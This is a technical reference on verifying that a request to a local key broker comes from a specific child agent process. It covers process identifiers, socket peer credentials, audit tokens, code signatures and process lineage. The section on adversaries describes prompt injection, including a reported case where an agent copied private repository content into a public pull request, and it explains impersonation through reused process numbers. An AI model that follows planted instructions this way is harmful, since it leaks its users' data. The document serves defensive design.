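# Verifying a Child Agent Process with Kernel Audit Records and Code Signatures

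## The problem and the argument in outline

A software agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action. Another program, the master process, can start an agent as a separate process, the child agent, on the same computer. Later, the master process or a service acting for it receives a message, a request for a key or a report of an action that appears to come from the child agent, and has to find out whether it did. The operating system can supply evidence of which process sent the message, which process started the sender, and which signed program the sender was running. Trusting the child agent on that evidence requires several assumptions, and most of the difficulty lies in those assumptions.

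In an invented example, an orchestrator called planner runs as process 4100 on a developer's laptop. It starts an agent called coder, process 4212. Coder starts a Python interpreter, process 4230, to run a script it has just written. Coder then requests the deployment key from a key broker, a small trusted service on the same laptop. The key is a secret that lets its holder put new code on a company's servers. Planner, coder and the interpreter all run under the developer's user account. The broker runs under its own account so that the other three cannot tamper with it.

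The broker receives a string of bytes containing the name "coder" over a local connection, and any program on the laptop could have sent it. Before answering, the broker would have to know whether the sender was process 4212, process 4230, or an unrelated process. It would also have to know whether planner started that process, since somebody could have started a second copy of coder by hand, and whether the process runs coder's program as its publisher released it. It would need some reason to think that nobody altered or dropped the records behind these answers. Even if every answer is satisfactory, the question remains whether this request justifies releasing the key.

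### Processes and the kernel

A process is a running program together with its memory and its open files and connections. The kernel is the core of the operating system, which creates processes and controls their access to memory, files and devices. The processor enforces the boundary between them by running the kernel in a privileged mode, kernel mode, and applications in a restricted one, user mode. Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode* explains that each Windows application gets a private address space, so one application cannot modify another's data. This applies to ordinary memory access; a process with sufficient rights can still write into another's memory through the operating system's debugging interfaces. To perform a privileged operation, a user-mode program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. Starting a process, opening a file and connecting to the broker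 all require system calls, so the kernel can record who did what.

Linux and other Unix-like systems usually create a new process in two steps, the first of which is a call named fork that duplicates the calling process. According to the *fork(2)* page of the Linux man-pages, the parent and the child have separate memory with the same content at the moment of the call, and the child has its own process number. The child also inherits copies of the parent's file descriptors, each of which refers to the same open file as the original. This applies to connections too, so a process that coder starts after connecting to the broker may also hold that connection.

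The second step, exec, replaces the program that the process is running with another and gives it fresh memory, but it doesn't create a new process. The *EXECVE(2)* page of the Linux Programmer's Manual calls the phrase "executing a new process" highly misleading because the process number stays the same. In the example, process 4212 was briefly a copy of planner before it became coder, and it could later become something else under the same number. The kernel also reuses numbers after processes exit. The broker needs to identify a process occurrence, which is one run of one program image in one process, and the number 4212 is not specific enough for that.

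A third call, spawn, combines the two steps. The Linux manual page *posix_spawn(3)* traces its origin to small machines that cannot support fork. Windows programs likewise create a process and load its program in a single call.

Scripts are a complication because when a process executes one, the kernel loads the interpreter named on the script's first line and passes it the script's path as an argument. The program in process 4230 is therefore Python, whatever the script does.

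### Hashes, signatures and certificate chains

The broker needs a short, reliable description of a program to recognise it. A hash function H turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same SHA-256 hash. The broker can therefore recognise a program of several hundred megabytes by storing only its 32-byte hash.

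A digital signature ties a program to a publisher, who keeps a private key *sk* and gives out the matching public key *pk*. The publisher computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, H(program)) and ships *s* with the program. Anyone can then hash the program and run Verify(*pk*, H(program), *s*), which succeeds only if the holder of *sk* signed that hash. Unlike a bare hash, a signature lets the broker accept a new release of coder without a new entry in its list, because the signer is the same. However, the broker now accepts everything the publisher ever signed, including old releases with known flaws, unless it adds further conditions.

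The public key is only a number, so a certificate is needed to connect it with a name. A certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a given key belongs to a given publisher. A higher authority may have signed that authority's own certificate. The broker follows this certificate chain upwards, checking each signature, until it reaches a trust anchor, which is a key that the broker's owner installed beforehand and that no higher authority vouches for.

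### Attester, verifier and evidence

Attestation means producing evidence about what a process or machine is, for someone else to check. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides the standard vocabulary. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published it as RFC 9334, an informational document. An attester produces evidence, which is a set of claims about itself. A verifier appraises the evidence against a policy and reference values, such as the expected hash of coder. A relying party then acts on the verifier's result. The document is written with remote machines in mind, such as a bank checking another system before transacting with it, but it also allows one machine to be both verifier and relying party, as the broker is here.

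Birkholz and colleagues divide the attester into a target environment, which the claims describe, and an attesting environment, which collects them. On the laptop, coder is the target and the kernel is the attesting environment. A target must be unable to give false information to the environment that measures it or to forge evidence about itself. A message in which coder states its own name and hash fails this test, but the kernel's identification of the process that opened a connection passes, provided that coder cannot alter the kernel. Birkholz and colleagues also require a secure tie between evidence and target, because a verifier might otherwise accept true claims about a more trustworthy environment than the one it is dealing with. The broker would make this mistake if it looked up an accurate record of process 4212 and then gave the key to process 4230.

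Evidence can come in layers. In the document's example, read-only memory measures the bootloader and the bootloader measures the kernel, which could then measure an application. The sequence has to begin with a root of trust, a component for which there is no evidence and which somebody, typically a manufacturer, vouches for. If the broker relies on the kernel's answers and on no lower layer, the kernel is its root of trust, even if the broker's designer didn't choose it as one.

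Evidence can also become outdated. To limit this, the verifier can send a nonce, an unpredictable number that the attester signs together with its claims. The signature shows that the attester signed after the verifier generated the number. Even then, Birkholz and colleagues concede, the attester's state may change immediately after it produces the evidence, and a single exec is enough to change the state of a process.

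They distinguish trust, which is a choice, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the other system and a reason for that choice. They also rank protection from process isolation by an ordinary operating system at the low end to specialised hardware at the high end. The laptop example, as it stands, is at the low end.

### Secrets, sandboxes and logs

The usual approach avoids the broker's problem by having planner give coder a secret token at the start. The broker then answers whoever presents the token. This is authentication by a secret, which establishes that the requester holds the token. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) distinguishes a credential, which proves an identity, from attestation, which proves the integrity of what the identity rests on.

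The difference matters in practice for agents. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) notes that coding agents inherit whatever credentials are in the developer's environment, and that these are bearer secrets, which anyone who holds them can use from any machine. Agents also read untrusted text and start subprocesses that their own safeguards do not observe. In the 2025 "s1ngularity" attack, one of the incidents Ganesan collects, malicious versions of the Nx package harvested 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developer machines, where any local process could read the keys on disk. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a figure of 45.6% of organisations running their agents on shared API keys, which cannot be used to distinguish one agent from another.

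Keeping the key in secure hardware prevents copying, but the process requesting a signature must still be identified. Ganesan notes that most desktop operating systems cannot attest to its identity. His own design, which signs only for processes it launched, relies instead on process lineage (the chain of process creations leading back to the launcher) and on code signatures where the system offers them. He describes the lineage check as a software control.

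Sandboxing restricts what a process can reach. It may limit the damage coder can do, but it gives the broker no information about who sent a request. It also has to leave openings, because an agent cannot do its job without files, tools or a network connection. A request for a deployment key is likely to go through one of those openings.

Logging is closer to attestation, because a log can serve as evidence. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, an IETF draft, define a format for signed records of what an agent read, wrote and called, and they intend the records to fit into evidence in the sense of RFC 9334. Their first stated goal is to assure that the recorded conversation is the one that took place. A signature alone cannot assure this. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that a valid signature shows that a configured signer produced the record,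 but not that the record includes every relevant fact or that its claims are true. A log written by coder's own software comes from the party being examined, whereas a kernel event record comes from outside it. The kernel, or a monitor inside it, produces such a record when a process starts, loads a program, opens a file or exits, though the record includes only what the monitor captured and kept.

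### Three adversaries

How much evidence the broker needs depends on which adversaries it must withstand. Ganesan names several for a coding agent. Some of them (a hostile server, a doctored cloud image) matter mainly once requests or agents leave the machine. Three matter on the laptop itself, and he places the last of these out of scope.

An attacker can steer coder by planting instructions in an issue, a README file or a tool's output that it reads. This technique is called prompt injection. In a 2025 GitHub case that Ganesan lists, an attacker filed such an issue in a public repository, and the agent that read it copied material from the user's private repositories into a public pull request. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same situation on scientific computing clusters as the "hijacked authorized agent". Every identity check succeeds because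 the agent is the legitimate one, so attestation that checks only identity cannot detect prompt injection.

Other code running as the same user, such as the install script of a compromised package, needs no special privileges to read the developer's files, connect to the broker and write "coder" in its request. It can also start a genuine copy of coder, which has a valid signature even though planner didn't start it. The Python interpreter is the reverse case, because it descends from planner but runs a program other than coder. A broker that checks only the signature will accept the copy of coder, and one that checks only the lineage will accept the interpreter.

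An administrator can stop the monitor, edit stored records and, on many systems, load code into the kernel. A compromised kernel can return any answer. Ganesan acknowledges that an administrator defeats his lineage check, and Li and colleagues assume that the attacker starts without administrator rights and that the defender controls the monitoring. These are sensible boundaries, but they mean that both designs assume the kernel reports accurately.

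### The six premises

The broker's argument for releasing the key can now be set out. It concludes that the sender may have what it asked for, and it needs all of the following:

1. **The sender is one identified process occurrence.** If this is false, the broker examines one process and gives the key to another.
2. **That process occurrence descends from the master process.** If this is false, a copy of coder that a stranger started gets the key intended for planner's copy.
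3. **It runs the code that the publisher signed.** If this is false, the signature is valid for a file on disk and irrelevant to the program that is asking.
4. **The records are complete and unaltered.** If this is false, a missing or edited entry may conceal the very process start or program load that would have changed the answer.
5. **The kernel is honest**, in the sense that it reports correctly what it has done. If this is false, the broker has no sound basis for accepting any of the first four premises.
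6. **Code identity**, meaning what a hash or signature says about the program, **is enough to decide what the process may do.** If this is false, the broker identifies coder correctly and still hands the key to an agent that is following an attacker's instructions.

Premise 5 is needed in every case, but premise 4 matters only when the broker depends on history. The kernel's current tables show whether process 4212 still exists, but if a process's parent has exited, records may be the only way to tell who started it.

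The first five premises concern facts about the machine, which better mechanisms can establish with more certainty. Premise 6 concerns the relation between a program and its behaviour. It is often roughly true of a backup tool, because the publisher decided most of what the tool does when writing it. Coder's next action, however, depends on text it has not yet read, so an adversary who controls only that text can influence what Coder does while the first five premises remain true.

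## Identifying one process and the sender of a message

The broker's first premise is that one identified process occurrence sent the request for the deployment key. The process number alone is not enough to establish this, because the kernel reuses numbers and a process keeps its number when exec replaces its program.

### How soon a number comes back

Linux normally assigns process numbers in ascending order, skips those still in use, and starts again near the bottom when it reaches a limit. With *N* numbers and *r* process creations a second, the sequence restarts after about *N*/*r* seconds. At 500 creations a second, the traditional limit of 32,768 gives 32,768/500 ≈ 66 seconds, and the highest limit on 64-bit Linux, 4,194,304, gives about 8,389 seconds, or 2.3 hours. A laptop rarely sustains 500 creations a second, so the higher limit makes accidental reuse unlikely. Any local program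 can still cause reuse deliberately by starting many processes of its own, although the higher limit makes this take longer.

A parent process can delay the reuse of its child's process number. When a process exits, a Unix-like kernel keeps its number and exit status until the parent collects the status, which is called reaping. Until then, the dead process is a zombie and no other process can get its number. Planner could therefore prevent the reuse of 4212 by not reaping coder. According to the Linux manual page *pidfd_open(2)*, this works only if planner has not told the kernel to discard its children's exit statuses and no other part of planner reaps the child first. The broker has no such control because it is not coder's parent.

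Reuse of process numbers can cause errors in ordinary software even without an attacker. The maintainers of the programming language Go describe a program in which one part waits for a child to exit while another is about to send it a signal. If the kernel reassigns the child's number before the signal is sent, the signal goes to the wrong process. *fix(sessions): harden recycled PID lock recovery follow-up* repairs a similar problem in software for running agents, where a session lock stored its owner's process number. In a container, an unrelated process could receive a dead owner's number, making the lock appear to be in use. Reuse can also affect monitoring records. In a chat archive of osquery (2020), a tool that presents system activity as database tables, a user complained that combining process events with other tables gave wrong results after a process number was reused.

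### Better identifiers

The simplest improvement is to identify a process by both its number and its start time. Linux records the start time, measured from boot, in field 22 of the process's *stat* file under /proc, the directory where the kernel reports on running processes. Container software in a repository hosted by Chromium reads the start time from this field, as does the fix for the session lock. The start time is usually counted in hundredths of a second, so two processes can share both values only if the kernel goes through all the process numbers within a hundredth of a second. With 32,768 numbers, that would require about 3.3 million new processes a second.

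Comparisons are often looser than that. *ProcessStartTimeHelper.cs*, a source file from Microsoft, identifies processes by number and start time so that watchdog programs keep working when a number is reused. According to its comments, two programs on Linux may compute slightly different start times for the same process because their estimates of the boot time differ. Older callers therefore accept a tolerance. If that tolerance were one second, a collision would need only 32,768 process creations a second. More seriously, the reader has to look up the start time by number, and the number may have been reassigned before the lookup. The start time also stays the same when a process calls exec, so the pair identifies a process but not a process occurrence.

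Linux has a stronger reference called a pidfd, which is a file descriptor that refers to a process. Brauner (2025), in *pidfds*, describes it as a stable, private handle that always refers to the same process. The descriptor points to an object inside the kernel instead of storing the process ID. After coder exits and planner reaps it, the kernel may give 4212 to another process, but the pidfd still refers to coder, so a signal sent through it fails instead of reaching the new process. Go's developers rely on this, and a comment in Go's *pidfd linux* notes that the race between waiting and signalling disappears when the library uses a pidfd.

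If planner creates coder with the CLONE_PIDFD option, the kernel returns the pidfd along with the process number, leaving no interval in which the number could be reassigned to another process. The call pidfd_open instead takes a number and returns a pidfd for whichever process has that number at the time. *what is a pidfd* calls this inherently racy unless a process opens a pidfd for itself, although under the manual page's conditions it is also safe for a parent with an unreaped child. The broker is neither the process itself nor its parent, so pidfd_open may give it a stable reference to the wrong process.

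A pidfd is meaningful only to a process that holds it, so it is no use in a log on its own. Since Linux 6.9, each process has also had a unique 64-bit number, which a program can read from the pidfd as its inode number (the number by which a file system normally identifies a file). According to *what is a pidfd*, this number is unique across containers and the kernel does not reuse it until the machine restarts. Two programs can therefore check whether their pidfds refer to the same process by comparing these numbers. The pidfd and its inode number stay the same on exec, so they identify the process but not the program image it is running.

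The macOS audit token makes that distinction. The kernel keeps this record of each process's user and group identifiers, number and version. The version changes when the kernel gives the number to a new process or when the same process loads a new program. If coder replaced itself with another program under number 4212, its old and new tokens would differ. Of the identifiers here, the token comes closest to naming what this reference calls a process occurrence.

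On Windows, a program can hold a process handle, which refers to the kernel's process object. Windows does not reuse the process ID while any handle to that object is open, whereas a pidfd keeps referring to the same process but does not reserve its ID. Go's developers still treat the two as counterparts and proposed a single method that returns a handle on Windows and a pidfd on Linux. Windows has no equivalent of exec, so a process normally runs one program image from start to exit, and its handle also identifies the occurrence. Handles, like pidfds, are unsuitable for logs, so Sysmon, Microsoft's free monitoring tool, writes a process GUID into its events that is intended to be unique across an organisation's machines. An analyst can use the GUID to connect a process's start with its later actions even if Windows has reused the process ID, but a process that receives a message does not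 get the sender's GUID with it.

### Who is at the other end of a Linux socket

The broker can use even a perfect identifier only if it can find out which process the identifier should be for. It therefore needs the kernel to identify the peer, the process at the other end of its connection. On Linux the usual channel is a Unix domain socket, which connects processes on one machine. A receiver can use the SO_PEERCRED option to get the peer's process number, user and group from the kernel rather than from the peer itself. Kerrisk's *socket.7, unix.7* specifies that the option covers connected stream sockets and pairs of sockets that a program creates together.

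However, the option returns the credentials that were in effect when the peer connected or created the socket pair, according to the Linux manual as quoted in pkg.go.dev's *peercred* (2025), the page for a small library built on the option. By the time the broker looks up process ID 4212, the connecting process may have exited and another may have taken its ID.

Linux 6.5 added an option without this flaw, SO_PEERPIDFD, which returns a pidfd for the peer. The patch in Openwall's *net* (2023) describes it as the direct analogue of SO_PEERCRED. The kernel keeps a reference to the peer from the time of connection, so the receiver never has to look up the process by its ID. In Miller's *Merge branch 'SCM_PIDFD-SCM_PEERPIDFD'*, the developer Alexander Mikhalitsyn says the change is meant to spare programmers the problem of reused process IDs.

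D-Bus, the message service through which many Linux desktop programs communicate, has adopted the SO_PEERPIDFD option. *Use PID FD if available from SO_PEERPIDFD, and return it via GetConnectionCredentials()* warns that attackers can impersonate other processes through reused process numbers. On older kernels, D-Bus opens a pidfd from the process number for its own use but does not pass it to clients, because its developers do not consider it safe enough. This supports what the manual pages imply, that a pidfd is only as reliable as the method used to obtain it. *PID FDs* (2024), a set of slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference, adds that a pidfd lets a service reliably track a process it did not start, such as coder in the broker's case.

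SO_PEERPIDFD describes the connection, not each message. On the server's side, it identifies the process that called connect. Suppose that coder connects to the broker and then starts the Python interpreter, which inherits the connection. If the interpreter writes a request, the broker will get a valid pidfd for coder. Planner might instead create a pair of sockets and hand one end to coder, which is a common way to connect a parent and child. As *what is a pidfd* explains, the option then identifies the process that created the pair, so planner would get a reference to itself.

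The remedy is to identify the sender of each message. If the receiver turns on SO_PASSPIDFD, the kernel attaches a pidfd for the sending process, under the name SCM_PIDFD, to the messages it delivers. The broker then gets process 4230's pidfd with the interpreter's request, even if coder opened the connection. However, a sender with CAP_SYS_ADMIN, a powerful administrative privilege, can name another process as the sender. This case falls under the adversary who controls the machine, and ordinary code in the developer's account doesn't normally have that privilege.

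### Mach messages and XPC

On macOS, processes exchange Mach messages, and the kernel can add a trailer with the sender's audit token to each message. The sender doesn't write the trailer. A receiver that reads the token learns which process, and which version of that process, sent the message. XPC, Apple's higher-level mechanism for communication between programs and their helper services, is built on Mach messages.

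In Apple Developer Forums' *Get token audit for a NSXPCConnection*, a developer asks how to get the token for an XPC client. An Apple support engineer replies that most people who ask this want to restrict access to a service, that the token is not the best way to do that, and that they should validate the client's signature instead. In recent versions of macOS, the receiver can set a code-signing requirement on the connection, which is a condition on the client's program and its signer. The system checks the requirement, so the receiver never handles a process number. This works well for a service that accepts any genuine copy of a program, but the broker should accept only the copy that planner started, and a signing requirement can't distinguish that copy from the others.

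Developers who build the check themselves still make the mistake that the requirement was meant to prevent. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24071* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in Native Access, a program from the music company Native Instruments that installs a privileged helper on macOS. The helper took the connecting client's process number and checked the code signature of whichever process had that number at the time of the check. Another process could acquire the number after the client connected, so a local user with few rights could gain the helper's rights. The entry gives the flaw a severity score of 7.8 out of 10.

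Native Instruments had not answered the researchers when the entry came out in February 2026, and no patch existed. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-24070* (2026), which covers a related flaw from the same advisory, was updated in April to report that version 3.24 fixes the identified issues. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24067* (2026) describes the same kind of flawed check in the privileged helper of Slate Digital Connect, a macOS product from another company. Developers can generally fix the flaw by identifying the sender of the message by its audit token, or by letting the system enforce the signing requirement, so that the signature check and the request concern the same process.

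The audit token must also come from the message that carries the request. Researchers found in 2023 that some macOS services read a genuine token at the wrong moment, when it belonged to a different sender than the one making the request.

### How SPIRE guards against reuse

SPIFFE is a standard for giving identities to running programs, which it calls workloads, and SPIRE is a widely used implementation. A SPIRE service on each machine issues credentials to local processes. Like the broker, it must first identify the process making the request. The SPIFFE Workload Endpoint specification assumes that a workload starts with no secret, so the service must not demand one. It suggests examining the kernel's socket state to identify the caller, and it forbids any method that needs the workload's active participation. It also recommends Unix domain sockets over network connections, which it permits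 only where the network itself can strongly authenticate the caller.

SPIRE handles the reuse of process numbers with a component called peertracker. According to its documentation, pkg.go.dev's *peertracker*, it supports Unix domain sockets on Linux, macOS and the BSD systems, and named pipes, a similar local channel, on Windows. It gives the service the caller's process number and a watcher that detects when the caller exits. A service that uses the number to investigate the process must call the function IsAlive *afterwards*.

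The watcher must begin to track the caller before the service looks up the caller's user and program, and the liveness check must come after those lookups. Suppose that tracking begins at time *t*₀ and the check succeeds at *t*₁. The kernel doesn't reassign a living process's number, so every lookup by that number between *t*₀ and *t*₁ must have reached the same process. If the check came before the lookups, the caller could exit after the check and another process could take its number before the lookups finished.

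kt (2026), in *SPIFFE/SPIRE Deep Dive*, describes how the Linux version does this. It gets the number through SO_PEERCRED, immediately opens the process's entry in /proc and keeps that entry open. Later it compares the start time it read from the open entry with the start time of the process that currently has the number. If the caller has exited, the read fails or the times differ.

kt's claim that this completely prevents reuse attacks goes too far, and SPIRE's documentation promises only exit detection. There is a short interval between the connection and the opening of the /proc entry. If the caller exits during it and another process takes the number, the watcher tracks the newcomer from the beginning and the liveness check succeeds. SO_PEERPIDFD can close this gap because the kernel holds the reference from the start. Program replacement is a separate problem. A caller that connects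 and then calls exec is still alive, with the same number and start time, so a lookup finds the program it loaded later and not the one that opened the connection.

### Six hard cases

A developer described most of these problems in the 2026 Apple Developer Forums thread *Supported public API to prebind a macOS process occurrence*. The developer wanted to identify a process occurrence before it sends anything and later check whether a given message came from that occurrence. The developer lists cases that a solution must handle and rejects process numbers, user accounts, code-signing identity and possession of the connection as insufficient on their own.

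The table shows whether each identifier above works in those cases. "Yes" means that the broker would correctly determine who sent the request if it had recorded that identifier for planner's coder.

| What the broker uses | Two running copies of one signed program | New program under the same number | Restart with a reused number | Queued message from an earlier process with the same number | Connection or sending right passed to another process | Request relayed by a proxy |
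|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process number from SO_PEERCRED | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| That number plus start time | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| pidfd of the connecting process (SO_PEERPIDFD) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| pidfd of the message's sender (SCM_PIDFD) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Audit token from the Mach trailer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Code-signing requirement on an XPC connection | No | Only if the programs differ in signature | Only if the programs differ in signature | Only if the programs differ in signature | Only if the programs differ in signature | No |
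| Windows process handle | Yes | Does not arise | Yes | Not supplied with messages | Not supplied with messages | Not supplied with messages |

Checking the start time does not identify the sender of a queued message, because the start time is not sent with the message. The broker would receive the sender's old process ID, look it up and find the start time of the process that has that ID now.

No identifier shows which process composed a request sent through a proxy, because each one identifies the process that delivered the request or opened the connection. The broker may therefore refuse a request from coder that a separate program forwards, and it will accept another program's request if coder forwards it. Agents make the second case fairly likely, since they run scripts and act on the output. The broker could refuse all forwarders, but a process identifier doesn't show whether coder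 is acting as one.

### Starting the child suspended

The remaining problem is how to record coder's identity before coder or anyone else can use it. A random value that the child makes up and sends in its first message doesn't help because, as the developer in the thread points out, the process that sends it identifies itself as coder before anyone has recorded which process to expect.

The engineer who answered calls the audit token the canonical identifier for this comparison, but says that the approach depends on who launches the process. A program that starts the child itself has more options than one that has to identify an application the user opened. Applied to planner and the broker, his accepted answer works as follows:

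1. Planner starts coder with posix_spawn and a flag that leaves the new process suspended. Coder has a number, which the kernel can't reuse while the process exists, but it has not yet run or sent anything.
2. Planner uses the number to obtain a reference to the kernel's record of the process, called a task, and reads coder's audit token from it.
3. Planner gives the token to the broker and lets coder run.
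4. When a request arrives, the broker reads the token in the message's trailer and compares it with the one it stored.

The answer covers the launch, the reading of the token and the comparison. The laptop example adds the handover to the broker, which needs its own protection. The broker must already be able to recognise planner; otherwise, any program in the developer's account could register itself as coder.

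The engineer strongly warns that code using these interfaces is more likely to break than a typical application. The interfaces are public, but they depend closely on how the kernel works internally, so Apple finds it harder to keep them stable. If the code does break, the engineer can't promise that there will be another way to get the same result. The method is therefore more reasonable for an internal tool, whose owner can test it against each macOS release, than for a product with many users. He asks the developer which of the two they are building.

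Strict comparison can also reject a legitimate coder. Some programs start through a small launcher that calls exec to load the real program. If the coder starts this way, Planner would record the launcher's token, and the broker would reject the coder because exec had changed the token's version. Planner has to either start the final program directly or register the new token after exec. If it registers the new token, it also needs a reliable way to confirm that exec loaded the expected program.

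Linux allows a similar arrangement with the parts described above. Planner creates the child with CLONE_PIDFD and passes the pidfd to the broker over a socket. The child starts out running planner's code and waits to load coder until the broker has recorded the pidfd's inode number. The broker then compares that number with the one from the pidfd on each later message. The inode comparison needs Linux 6.9 or later. Because the pidfd survives exec, the check still works after the child loads coder, but the broker would not detect coder later replacing itself with another program. To detect that, the broker would have to inspect the program again or consult a record of program loads.

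If the product mainly deals with child processes, the engineer suggests that the developer look at es_new_descendants_client, a new interface in the macOS 27 beta that may be more suitable.

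## Descent from the master process

Once the broker knows that process 4230 sent a request, it has to establish that an unbroken chain of process creations leads from planner to 4230. The parent field in a process listing records a slightly different relation. This field and other records that operating systems keep are easy to mistake for records of descent.

### Four relations between processes

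A process's current parent is the process that the kernel will notify when it exits. On Linux and macOS, the parent can change during the process's life. The original creator is the process that made the call that created it. The creator can't change, but the kernel may not keep a record of it. On Linux, the two can differ from the start, because a program can ask the kernel to make a new process its sibling instead of its child. Premise 2 is about the chain of creators up to planner.

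macOS also keeps track of a responsible process, for the benefit of its privacy system, Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC). When a program tries to use the camera or read protected files, TCC has to decide which application to name in the dialog that asks the user. Child processes inherit permissions, so TCC looks for the application behind them. If the developer started planner from a terminal window, the terminal is normally the responsible process for planner, coder and the interpreter. It is also responsible for a copy of coder that somebody starts by hand in the same window. That works for a permission dialog, but the broker could not use it to tell planner's coder from the other copy.

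A process may also belong to a group that the system manages as a unit. Linux has control groups (cgroups), which can limit the memory and processor time of all their members together, and Windows has job objects. A new process normally joins its creator's group and remains there after the creator exits. *processkit 0.9.2*, the source code of a library for managing child processes, notes that macOS has neither mechanism. There, the library uses process groups, an older Unix facility, but a child can leave its process group by calling setsid, which starts a new session.

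The table applies the four relations to the laptop example.

| What happens | Current parent | Original creator | Responsible process on macOS | Group on Linux or Windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder starts the interpreter | Coder | Coder | The terminal | Coder's group |
| Coder then exits | A new parent on Linux and macOS; coder's old number on Windows | Coder | The terminal | Coder's group |
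| Coder asks a system service to start a program | Usually the service | Usually the service | Often the new program itself | Whichever group the service chooses |
| On Windows, coder starts a program and names another process as its parent | The named process | Coder | Does not arise | The named process's group |

### Orphans

A process whose parent has exited is an orphan. Unix-like kernels give it a new parent so that some process can collect its exit status. On macOS the new parent is launchd, the first process the system starts. On Linux it is the nearest living ancestor that has declared itself a subreaper (a process that adopts orphans), or process 1 if there is none. On many Linux desktops, this is the copy of the service manager systemd that runs the user's session. Windows does not change the orphan's recorded parent process ID, which may later belong to an unrelated process.

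If coder exits while the interpreter is still running, a search up the parent fields from 4230 goes straight to launchd or systemd and may never reach planner. A developer posted a small program that shows this effect in the Endpoint Security section of Apple's developer forums. In the program, a worker creates a process through a short-lived intermediate. On macOS 15.6.1, the surviving process had process 1 as its parent and its own session, and it continued writing to a log. Another developer found that on macOS 27.0, detached processes kept the same unique identifier and version number after launchd became their parent. The process can therefore still be identified after launchd adopts it, but its parent field no longer shows which process created it.

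Many legitimate background services detach themselves in the same way. The detection rules that Y-Security republishes still look for processes that appear under launchd without a lineage, because detachment also hides what started a program. *The Unix process API is unreliable and unsafe* treats it as a flaw in Unix itself that processes can easily outlive their creators. Its list of flawed solutions includes process groups, signals the kernel sends when a parent dies, and nested job objects on Windows.

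An intermediate process can also crash before reporting a child it created. A third developer in Apple's forum describes this happening to a worker under a trusted root process, which left the root process with a descendant it could not identify. The design assumed that every creator would keep running long enough to report its children. The fix is to get the information from the kernel instead, through a record of the creation or through group membership.

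On Linux, planner can avoid part of the problem by declaring itself a subreaper before it starts coder. When a process below planner exits and leaves a child behind, the kernel then gives the child to the nearest living subreaper above it, which is either planner or a process between the two. If the child is in its own PID namespace, as in a container, the new parent may be the container's first process, but that process also descends from planner if the container was created inside the tree. As long as planner is alive, the parent fields of its living descendants still lead to it. However, they no longer show every creator, so planner may be unable to determine which of two agents started an orphan. The broker also has to check that no process ID was reused while it was reading the chain, because it reads one step at a time.

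A cgroup can provide evidence of descent even after planner exits. Suppose a trusted service creates a group and puts only coder in it. Another process can enter the group when a member creates it, or when someone with permission moves or starts it there. If nobody uses that permission to add an outside process, every member is coder or one of its descendants. On Linux 6.13 or later, the broker can read the group's identifier through the sender's pidfd, without another lookup by process number.

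This argument depends on who controls the group. Linux systems often let users manage the groups within their own sessions. Other code in the developer's account could then move itself into coder's group, or coder could leave it. An administrator can prevent both by keeping the group outside the part of the hierarchy that the user controls.

### Programs that a service starts

A program can also cause another to start without creating it. On macOS, a program usually opens an application by sending a request through a system framework, and launchd starts the application. A Linux program can have systemd start a service, and a command-line tool for containers may have a background service start the container. In each case, the requester sends a message and a different process makes the creation call, so the new program descends from that process, not the requester.

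Coder may use a scheduler to run a script every hour, then exit long before the first run. When the scheduler starts the script, the kernel correctly records the scheduler as the creator of the script's process. The only record of Coder's request is an entry in a file or in the scheduler's own records.

A process's group may not match its descent here as well. When systemd-run, a command-line tool that comes with systemd, starts a program as a new service, systemd creates the process. In another mode, the tool runs the program itself but places it in a new group, so the program descends from whoever ran the tool but is no longer in the same group.

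Commercial monitoring products have also got parentage wrong on macOS. Broadcom's *macOS Sensor Wrongly Identifying Parent Process* reports that a Carbon Black sensor gave a wrong or unknown parent for programs started through XPC, including Google Chrome. Broadcom's *Incorrect attribution of OSX process_path events with filemod event paths* reports that version 7.4.0 of a related sensor attributed some file changes to launchd instead of the process that made them. That sensor correctly looked up processes by number and version, but it added a child to its table only after processing the child's program load, so earlier lookups found no entry for the child.

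Event logs can misattribute changes made during process creation. A developer reports in *Endpoint Security Framework Bug* that when a program used posix_spawn to start a child under another user account, the event log attributed the change of user to the parent. A verifier that trusted the entry would wrongly conclude that the parent had changed its own user.

### The parent field on Windows

On Windows, a program that creates a process can name a different process as the parent, provided it has sufficient rights over that other process. Windows itself does this legitimately, for example when a user approves a request to run a program as administrator. A system service creates the program but names the requesting process as its parent, so a process listing shows the relation the user would expect.

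The parent field can name a process other than the one that created the child. If code in the developer's account has the necessary rights over planner, it can start a genuine copy of coder with planner listed as the parent. A broker that relied on the field would accept this copy. The new process also takes other properties from the named parent, including its job object, so the same method could fool a check of job membership too.

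The fix is to record which process actually created the child. When Windows notifies a monitoring driver of a new process, it supplies both the parent's process ID and the thread that made the call. The broker should use the creator to decide descent, although a mismatch between the creator and the listed parent doesn't prove an attack, because the administrator dialog also causes one. The broker should also limit which processes can name planner or coder as a parent, which is difficult while everything runs under one account.

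### The descendants client in macOS 27

Apple has added an interface scoped by process descent. Security products on macOS receive kernel records through the Endpoint Security framework, and a program that subscribes to these records is called a client. A client can receive notify events, which record that something happened, and auth events, which hold an operation until the client allows or denies it.

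The function es_new_descendants_client creates a client that receives events only about the calling process and its descendants. According to Apple's *es_new_descendants_client(_:_:)* (2026), the client receives notify events about the calling process, and both notify and authorization events about descendants at any depth, whether they were created before or after the call. The client can therefore stop a descendant from loading a program or renaming a file. It can't stop a process from forking, because Endpoint Security reports forks only as notify events, but it can refuse the program that the new process tries to load.

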